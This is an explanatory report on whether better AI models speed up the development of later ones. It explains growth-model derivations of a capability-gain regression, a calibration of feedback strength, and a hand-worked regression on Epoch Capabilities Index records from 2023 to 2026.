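# Do earlier AI models speed up the building of later ones? Regressing capability gains on starting capability

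## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI companies now use their existing models to help build the next ones, by having them write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If this help matters much, a better model should make the next improvement come faster. The question in this report is whether it does.

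In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much the capabilities of the next generation of models rise when current model capabilities rise by one unit. One way to estimate this is to take the published scores of AI models, divide the record into periods of equal length, and check whether the periods that began with better models saw more progress.

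### Three patterns and one equation

Suppose that the best available model scores 100 on some test of general ability, and that somebody writes down the best score again every six months. Three invented histories could run like this:

| Pattern | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Gains | Slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Rising gains | 100 | 108 | 117 | 127 | 8, 9, 10 | about 0.12 |
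| Falling gains | 100 | 108 | 115 | 121 | 8, 7, 6 | about −0.13 |

Scores go up in every row, and after six months nobody could tell the rows apart. The question is whether the gains grow as the models get better, and even fast improvement doesn't settle that by itself.

A *window* is the fixed stretch of time over which someone measures progress, six months in this case. The *starting capability* is the score of the best available model on the first day of the window. The *gain* is the score at the end of the window minus the starting capability. In the row with rising gains, the second window has a starting capability of 108 and a gain of 9. The test then consists of fitting a straight line through all the windows:

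gain = a + b × starting capability + error

The error is the part of a window's gain that the line misses. The slope, b, is the number of extra points gained per point of starting capability. With rising gains it is about 0.12, so a starting score 10 points higher is associated with about 1.2 more points of gain over the following six months. The constant a only sets the height of the line. In the same row it is about −3.7, which is the predicted gain if the best model scored zero, a case that isn't of interest here.

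Suppose that only starting capability changed from window to window, while staff, computing power, data and everything else stayed the same. A positive slope would mean that better models bring larger gains, and a negative slope would mean that gains shrink as models improve. A slope of zero would mean that the gain is the same wherever the window starts, but AI's contribution could still be growing. For example, suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 8 points to 7 to 6 over three windows, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. If AI added 0, 1 and 2 points, the recorded gain would be 8 points in every window. The slope would be zero even though AI supplied a quarter of the progress in the last window.

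### Feedback, compounding and self-sustaining acceleration

That example shows why some claims that people often conflate should be kept separate. The weakest is that there is *feedback*, meaning that existing models have some effect on how fast later models improve, whether or not it is enough to raise the overall growth rate. Few people dispute this. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, and AI has done so for a long time. The size of the effect is less clear. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The extra code also created a new bottleneck, because people still had to review it.

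*Compounding* is a stronger claim than feedback. It holds when the help from better models outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress, so that, with other inputs equal, a higher starting capability brings a larger gain. That difficulty can be substantial, and Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The slope b is evidence about compounding, and it can be zero or negative even when feedback is large.

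*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that capability growth speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Compounding in a period of fast-growing inputs does not establish it, because "other inputs equal" also covers a comparison of two windows in which computing power grew equally fast. Better models might bring larger gains in such windows only because new chips kept arriving for them to run experiments on, and the acceleration could stop if the new chips did. If inputs stayed constant, a positive slope would be evidence of both compounding and self-sustaining acceleration.

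All of these claims could be true without AI working alone. Cunningham and colleagues treat automation separately, and count AI research as automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. A machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if the work has to wait for computing power, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. AI research could also speed up substantially before automation is complete. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility.

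People use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for this subject, in different senses. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper noted in a research note for METR that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback at all, while Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is close to self-sustaining acceleration. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), describes a "prosaic" version, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", and contrasts it with a "maximalist" version in which an AI system designs its own successor.

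The maximalist version, which is also the definition in Anthropic's own essay, is about autonomy, so it matches none of the three claims. News coverage tends to merge all these meanings. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the term means AI that "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities", which makes the explosion part of the definition when it should be a claim that needs evidence. The technical literature is not much clearer. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that the vocabulary of self-improvement "conflates fundamentally different ambitions".

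An older idea, which the philosopher David Chalmers called a proportionality thesis in 2010, is closer to the regression. The thesis, which Cunningham includes in his collection, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Even if Chalmers is right, a greater capacity to design does not guarantee a larger gain, because the design problem may have become harder in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues gave up "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and worked with the strength of the feedback instead, which seems better.

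### How to read a capability score

The regression requires a numerical measure of model capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks together. Benchmarks are the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Scores on a single benchmark would approach the maximum too soon for it to keep distinguishing between models. On SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from software projects, models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic.

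An ECI score means little by itself but is useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues fitted the index to the computing power used to train each model, and their estimate works out to about 15 points for every tenfold increase. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

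The other common measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, and the model itself may finish much sooner. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first measurement of that model gave a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since re-measured the model. Researchers usually count progress in doublings, so a move from 4 to 8 minutes counts as much as a move from 4 to 8 hours.

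Both measures have defects, and those defects can change the sign of the slope.

### How sure is a slope?

A statistics program fits the line by choosing the values of a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors over all windows. It will return a slope for any set of windows with at least two different starting capabilities, even if the data are mostly noise. Some of the noise arises because benchmark scores vary by chance, and some because a company may release a model in the last week of one window or the first week of the next for reasons unrelated to research. If history had run again under the same conditions, the slope would have been somewhat different.

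The *standard error* estimates how much the slope would typically vary from one such run to another. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, produced by a method that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 runs if its assumptions held. With plenty of independent data, the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

If the slope were 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, the confidence interval would run from 0.08 to 0.16, well above zero. With a standard error of 0.10, it would run from −0.08 to 0.32, which is consistent with gains that fall, stay equal or rise steeply as starting capability increases. Reporting the second result as "no effect" would be wrong, because the data are too weak to show whether there is one.

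The same reading applies to ratios, except that 1 means "no change". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Since the interval excludes 1, chance alone is a poor explanation for the change. The interval doesn't identify the cause, which could be more staff, a new training method or help from AI.

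### Why the answer matters

Forecasts depend on the answer. If the three invented histories continue for another 18 months, with each gain rising or falling by one point as before, they end at 148, 163 and 133. The highest and lowest are then 30 points apart after three years, even though all three histories began with the same first window. If these were ECI points, that gap would be roughly the effect of a hundredfold increase in training compute.

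Forecasters change their minds over this sort of evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that such a gain would "radically shorten" its author's timelines, the dates by which he expects very capable AI. But he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as useful as having every employee do everything at four times the speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026.

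Developers' safety rules also depend on it. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as two years of progress in one, and says that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

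On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the documentation was assessing a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

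A threshold of this kind is related to the slope of a regression, but the threshold can be met while the slope stays at zero. This could happen if the threshold is measured against the pace the company would have managed without AI, and AI doubles a pace that would otherwise have halved. If the threshold is measured against the company's own past pace, a doubling would push the slope above zero whatever its cause.

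Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. A regression on published scores is much cruder than METR's eleven weeks of work inside the company, but anyone can rerun it.

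## What growth models say the slope measures

Economists have long had equations for how research produces better technology. With two further assumptions about AI, those equations yield the regression of gain on starting capability. The slope equals how much models help research minus how quickly research gets harder.

### From research effort to a slope

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. If A doubles, they need half as much. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its basic predictive accuracy by a factor of 700.

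The first equation, adapted from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, describes how fast A grows:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is research effort, the combined input of people, experiments and AI assistance. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort raises the growth rate. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If φ is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once algorithms are four times as efficient.

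The second equation turns efficiency into a capability score C, in ECI points:

C = κ ln A + κ ln T

T is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. κ (kappa) is how many points the score rises when A grows by a factor of about 2.7. Both terms have the same κ because, in the model, halving the compute a system needs has the same effect as doubling the compute available.

Finally, models help with research. If people and machines would supply effort R₀ without that help, then

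R = R₀ × e^(θC)

Here θ (theta) measures how much earlier models help build later ones. At θ = 0.1, a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by about 10%.

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and inserting the third gives

ln(growth rate of A) = λ ln R₀ + λθC − φ ln A

The second equation says that ln A equals C/κ − ln T. Putting that in place of ln A gives

ln(growth rate of A) = (λθ − φ/κ) × C + λ ln R₀ + φ ln T

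If outside effort R₀ and compute T are constant, so are the last two terms, and the logarithm of the growth rate is linear in C with slope λθ − φ/κ. With compute fixed, the score rises only through A, so the logarithm of the speed at which it rises has the same slope.

This slope is in logarithms, whereas the regression slope b is in points of gain per point of starting capability. The two always have the same sign, and over short windows b is roughly the average gain multiplied by the logarithmic slope. For example, if the logarithmic slope is 0.02 and gains are around 8 points, b is about 0.16.

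The line slopes upward when λθ is larger than φ/κ, or equivalently when

(λ/φ) × θ × κ > 1

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They write it as a product of three elasticities, which this report calls the *loop strength*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first elasticity is the return to research, λ/φ. The second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to efficiency. These are θ and κ, respectively, if capability is measured as e raised to the ECI score. Cunningham and colleagues do not derive a regression from this condition, so they are not responsible for any error in that step.

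In this simple model, compounding and self-sustaining acceleration occur under the same condition, because outside inputs change the line's intercept but not its slope. The conditions would differ if better models were useful only to companies that kept adding chips for experiments.

In these equations, the slope can be zero or negative even when feedback is strong. At a loop strength of 0.9, help from models cancels nine tenths of the rising difficulty, but gains still shrink if inputs are held constant, so the slope is negative. If the loop strength is 0.5, compute is constant and outside effort grows by a fixed percentage every year, progress settles into a steady pace and the regression shows a slope of zero. That pace is twice what the same growth in effort would produce without help from models, so half of the progress would disappear without AI. In general, feedback multiplies the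 steady pace by 1/(1 − loop strength).

The slope can also be positive without any feedback from models. For example, θ could be zero, so that models contribute nothing, while research effort doubles every year for a while and then triples every year. With λ equal to φ and κ at 6.5 (explained below), progress from algorithms rises from about 4.5 to about 7.1 points a year. Later windows then start with better models and have larger gains, so the slope is positive. A positive slope therefore can't be read as feedback until growth in staff and compute is accounted for.

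### A calibration: 15% needed, about 9% reported

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the terms in their condition. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives λ/φ as long as efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. They assume that efficiency triples every year, based on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff at the leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the return is 1. They set κ to 6.5 by converting their fit of about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute to points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

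They found almost no direct evidence on θ, so they solved for the value at which the loop strength reaches 1, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. To reach it, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive.

For comparison, the loop strength can also be estimated from what engineers report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made software engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, engineers estimated their gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude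 Opus 4.8 works out to 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56.

At that value, the model predicts a negative slope if inputs are held constant. The calculations in the table start from the calibration's pace of algorithmic progress, about 7.1 ECI points a year, and then hold compute and outside effort constant, with λ and φ both set to 1.

| θ (help per ECI point) | Loop strength | Gains in three successive half-years |
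|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8, 2.0, 1.5 |
| 0.087 (about 9%) | 0.56 | 3.2, 2.6, 2.2 |
| 0.154 (the threshold) | 1 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | 3.9, 4.8, 6.1 |

In the 9% row, a line through the three windows has a slope b of about −0.17. The gains would fall in any case, but the calibration fixes only the ratio of λ to φ, so they could fall faster or more slowly than this. Real inputs have kept growing, which raises the slope towards zero. A flat slope in the public record is therefore roughly what we should expect if the 9% figure is right, and can't be used to refute that figure.

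The comparison of 15% with 9% is weak evidence, because both numbers change a lot when the inputs change. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress. One estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, which raises the threshold to 18%. An estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the whole training process lowers it to 13%. A more recent estimate for the whole process, tenfold a year, lowers it to 7%, which is below the 9% implied by engineers' reports and so reverses the calibration's conclusion.

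Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration leaves out this use because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending it represents.

κ is the best measured of the inputs, but it comes from what happens when developers add compute, and the model's assumption that better algorithms work the same way may be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. An appendix to the economics paper models the extreme case, in which new algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute were frozen in that case, capability would stall however good the algorithms became.

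Most of the doubts about the 9% suggest that it is too high. It relies on engineers' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic survey of 130 employees whose typical answer was about the same, and the company said that figure likely overstates the gain. Engineering is also only one part of research, and speeding it up does little for an experiment that is waiting for chips. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the engineers were describing their work around the time of Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. METR surveyed a wider range of technical workers and got answers of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

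A second way to estimate θ also gives a low figure. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, θ equals the share of the budget spent on running AI models, multiplied by a measure of how many extra copies of a model one more point of capability is worth. Older data suggest that a point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Even at the upper end, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low.

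The strongest reason to think 9% is too low for the present is that it is an average over 16 points, and the authors believe the return is rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If engineers got the whole fourfold gain from the last nine points, the return over those nine would be right at the threshold. Two of them later described the calibration, in their research note for METR, as "very loose" and a first draft. They said the most uncertain link was the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

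### What happens when AI does all the research

Earlier work on software mostly studied the return to research, λ/φ. Cunningham and colleagues cite two examples, a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Both estimate that software progress does not accelerate without additional feedback, so φ is above zero. But Eth and Davidson argue that if AI automates AI research, the extra feedback could overcome these diminishing returns.

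Davidson had already given a simple test for this case, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes. The test uses r, the number of times software output doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last with the same hardware, but if r is too low, doublings take longer and longer. In the equations above, r corresponds to λ/φ. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so θ × κ equals 1 and the condition depends only on the return to research.

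The return in the calibration is also 1, so it doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down under a fully automated research programme. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that experts "disagree wildly" about how much progress would accelerate. Those who doubt an explosion expect new algorithms to get harder to find or software progress to depend on physical resources such as compute.

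A newer calibration, using a different model, is also inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two effects that θ combines: more capable models can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient models can do more work on the tasks they have already taken over with the same compute. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is improving at about the minimum rate needed. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, 49% of the draws produced acceleration, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. That rate is also the number that most easily overturns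 the 15% threshold.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration above, the loop strength of 0.56 would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength credits a model published by the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues all belong, so he seems to be using the same condition with less generous inputs. If he kept their return to research and their κ, his range would mean that 16 ECI points had raised research productivity by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. METR's survey found similar gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would leave the loop between 3.6 and 7.3 times too weak. Naam's estimate and theirs may therefore differ mainly because they assume different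 gains in research productivity.

Naam's evidence comes largely from a report by OpenAI on its internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. On tasks of about 15 minutes, they succeeded 80% of the time. In a similar chart from Anthropic, models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. These figures are good evidence against the idea that AI could soon run a laboratory alone, but they are a poor guide to θ, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save a researcher most of the day.

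Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, adds that running more agents in parallel brings sharply diminishing gains on hard problems. In the equations, λ would be low, and a company that used better models to multiply its artificial workforce would gain less than the number of agents suggests. Naam also says that the conclusion should change as the data do, and he had conceded in the first post that he could be wrong, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI.

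Noah Smith, who published both posts on his blog, commented that Naam's case rests on many assumptions and called himself agnostic. His later piece, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the debate that followed. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports Naam. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to better than the best humans within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. Once models match the best AI researchers, he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

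If Patel is right, θ is not a constant, and a value estimated from past models will miss the jump. But a fiftyfold increase in work need not speed up progress fiftyfold, because the gain depends on λ and on whether all those researchers have the compute to test their ideas.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which appeared after Naam's first post, attributes perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to this figure. Even if the figure is right, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself, because a one-off increase in help from AI speeds up progress no matter how strong or weak the loop is.

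### Delay and losses between generations

The derivation assumed that a better model improves research immediately and that all of its help is used. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He calculates a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It equals χ × a / σ, where a is the potential help from a one-point improvement, χ (chi) is the fraction of that help that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later generations. The number corresponds to the loop strength, with χa in place of λθ and σ in place of φ/κ.

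Losses can determine whether the gain reaches the level the loop needs. With λ at 1 and the calibration's threshold of about 15%, a potential gain of 20% per point would be above the threshold, but if only 60% of it survived, the realized gain would be 12%, which is below it. Some AI-written work fails its tests, some can't safely be run, and some waits for a human reviewer or never makes it into the next model. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects such friction to grow as companies add compute and agents. An engineer who reports being four times as productive is describing the help before most of these losses, which is another reason to treat the 9% as a ceiling on the average.

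A company has to train a new model, test it and bring it into use before the model can help with the next one. Burtsev finds that this delay doesn't change the threshold but slows the growth of any advantage above it, so the growth would take longer to notice. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and the pace of algorithmic progress used in the table, a small extra gain in capability would double in about 3.2 years with no delay, 5.2 years with a six-month delay and 7.1 years with a one-year delay. More research effort can speed up the doubling, but with a six-month delay it takes at least 1.9 years however much effort a company adds.

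A self-amplifying process could therefore run for years before a regression on half-year windows detected it. Delay also rules out some predictions of the simple equations. If the growth in the last row of the table continued, capability would become infinite after about three years. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth can't happen unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

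Burtsev warns that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, because a well-funded programme can advance quickly without it. He prefers separate estimates of the feedback and the rising difficulty to the slope of a benchmark trend. The regression on starting capability is a better test than the trend alone because it shows whether the pace changes, but it can estimate only the difference between feedback and rising difficulty. A logarithmic slope of −0.07 could mean that earlier models help substantially but difficulty rises steeply enough to outweigh that help, or that they don't help and difficulty rises gently.

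The slope also depends on whose models go into the regression. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither would accelerate alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. A regression on one company's models could miss this, which is a reason to measure starting capability by the best model from any company.

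### Growth spurts

AI is likely to help more with some parts of training than others, although the discussion so far has treated algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest effects where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and smaller effects where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. They show that this unevenness can produce a temporary spurt of progress.

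A training run might use 100 units of compute, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI halves the compute needed for the first process, the total falls to 75. A second halving brings it to 62.5, and a third to about 56. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, these three steps add 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. The total can't fall below 50, so the whole series adds at most 4.5 points unless AI also starts to help with the second process. Natural ceilings have the same effect. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can at most double its speed.

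During a spurt, gains may well grow as models improve, even with frozen inputs, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration may hold temporarily. Later the easy improvements run out and the gains shrink. Burtsev gets the same pattern for a research field with a fixed limit, where progress becomes so hard near the limit that the reproduction number drops back below 1 until somebody finds a new approach. A single straight line fitted to the whole period would mix rising and falling gains, and could be nearly flat even though the pace was never steady.

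## Running the regression on the public record of frontier models

Nobody seems to have published this exact regression. The closest work, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), examines whether progress has sped up over time, which is a slightly different question from whether gains grow with starting capability. It fits eight kinds of curve to the ECI and three other measures, each time using only the earlier part of the data, and compares how well the curves predict scores up to six months ahead.

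Some of those curves correspond to definite slopes. A straight line over time gives a slope of zero. If scores follow an exponential curve, score = A + B × e^(ct), then the gain over a window of length w is

gain = (e^(cw) − 1) × (starting capability − A)

and the regression slope is e^(cw) − 1. A positive slope therefore means that the score itself is growing exponentially above some base level A.

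On three of the four measures, including the ECI, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two straight lines imply a regression slope of zero within each era. Across the whole record the slope would still be positive, because the later windows belong to the faster era and start with better models. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. In an update with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 6 ECI points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024.

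### Seven half-years, worked by hand

The same update includes a table of every model that set an ECI record on its release. Taking the best score as of each 15 March and 15 September from March 2023 gives seven half-year windows. The top score at the end of the last window belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That was too late for the table, so its score of 167 comes from a later Epoch page.

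The average starting capability is 138.11, and the average gain is 5.83. For each window, the calculation multiplies the starting capability minus 138.11 by the gain minus 5.83.

| Window | Best model at the start | Starting capability | Gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–Sep 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 0.00 | 69.5 |
| Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 0.32 | 65.7 |
| Mar–Sep 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 10.13 | −49.9 |
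| Sep 2024–Mar 2025 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.03 | −0.3 |
| Mar–Sep 2025 | o1 | 142.67 | 7.33 | 6.8 |
| Sep 2025–Mar 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 8.55 | 32.3 |
| Mar–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 8.45 | 53.6 |

The products add up to 177.7, and the squared differences in starting capability add up to 1,000.9. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.178, so when a window's starting model is 10 points better, the gain tends to be about 1.8 points larger. If that relationship held, the pace of progress would double roughly every two years.

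The comparison assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the index so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The standard error is 0.116. The line is off by about 3.7 points for a typical window, which is a lot when the average gain is 5.8. With only seven windows, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way, from −0.12 to 0.48. The data therefore fit anything from gains that shrink slightly as models improve to gains that grow very steeply.

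The final score is a smaller source of doubt. Epoch re-estimates all its scores from time to time, which could account for up to about a point of Astra's 167. Subtracting a full point would lower the slope to 0.157.

### GPT-4's year in the lead

Most of the slope comes from the year in which no model beat GPT-4. The first two rows of the table contribute 135 of the 178 in the sum of products, because they combine the lowest starting capability with almost no gain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since then has been about seven weeks.

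There is a reasonable case for keeping that year in the regression. If weak models give researchers little help, we should see slow progress when starting capability is low, and dropping the year would remove the evidence for the hypothesis. But the year is one episode, and splitting it into two windows makes it look like two observations.

The record also omits progress that other companies made during that time. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023 and its Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Only the last 0.3 of those 7 points counts as a gain, because scores below GPT-4's leave the record unchanged. The zero in the first row therefore reflects OpenAI's lead in March 2023 and is a poor measure of how productive AI research was in the months that followed.

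The scores from this period are also less certain than the later ones. The 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus, so the true gain over GPT-4's year could have been several points. A longer record would make that year matter less. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 for another analysis, but it warns that scores before 2023 are highly uncertain.

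Dropping windows from the start of the record changes the result twice:

| Windows in the regression | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.178 | 0.116 |
| The five from March 2024 | −0.019 | 0.071 |
| The four from September 2024 | 0.112 | 0.038 |

Without GPT-4's year, the slope disappears. The window with the lowest starting capability is then March to September 2024, which also has the largest gain of all the windows, and this one window raises the left end of the line. Its gain is large because o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, raised the record by 6.6 points when it was released on 12 September, three days before the window closed.

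Dropping that window too leaves gains of 6.0, 7.3, 8.6 and 8.5, and the slope is positive again. The standard error is now small, but with only four windows the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side, so it runs from −0.05 to 0.28 and includes zero. Using the usual two standard errors would make the result look convincing when it isn't.

This small standard error is even smaller with the scores in Epoch AI's July table, from a few weeks earlier. With those scores and the same 167 for Astra, the last four gains are 6.2, 7.3, 7.9 and 9.1. They lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of 0.131 and a standard error of 0.010. Even the wider interval, from 0.09 to 0.18, then excludes zero.

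Between July and September, Epoch revised GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 157.9 to 158.6, and the other scores involved moved by less than 0.1. The higher score for March 2026 made the gain before that date larger and the gain after it smaller, which broke the pattern and nearly quadrupled the standard error. The index's 90% intervals are several points wide, so a pattern in four gains that such a small revision can break deserves little weight.

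### Moving the dates

The choice of 15 March and 15 September as window boundaries was arbitrary. Moving one boundary from 15 to 1 September 2024 lowers the score on that date from 136.6 to 130.0, because o1-mini was not out yet. The gain for the window ending there falls from 10.1 to 3.5, and the gain for the next window rises from 6.0 to 12.7. The slope over all seven windows hardly changes, from 0.178 to 0.189, but the slope over the last four goes from 0.11 to −0.14.

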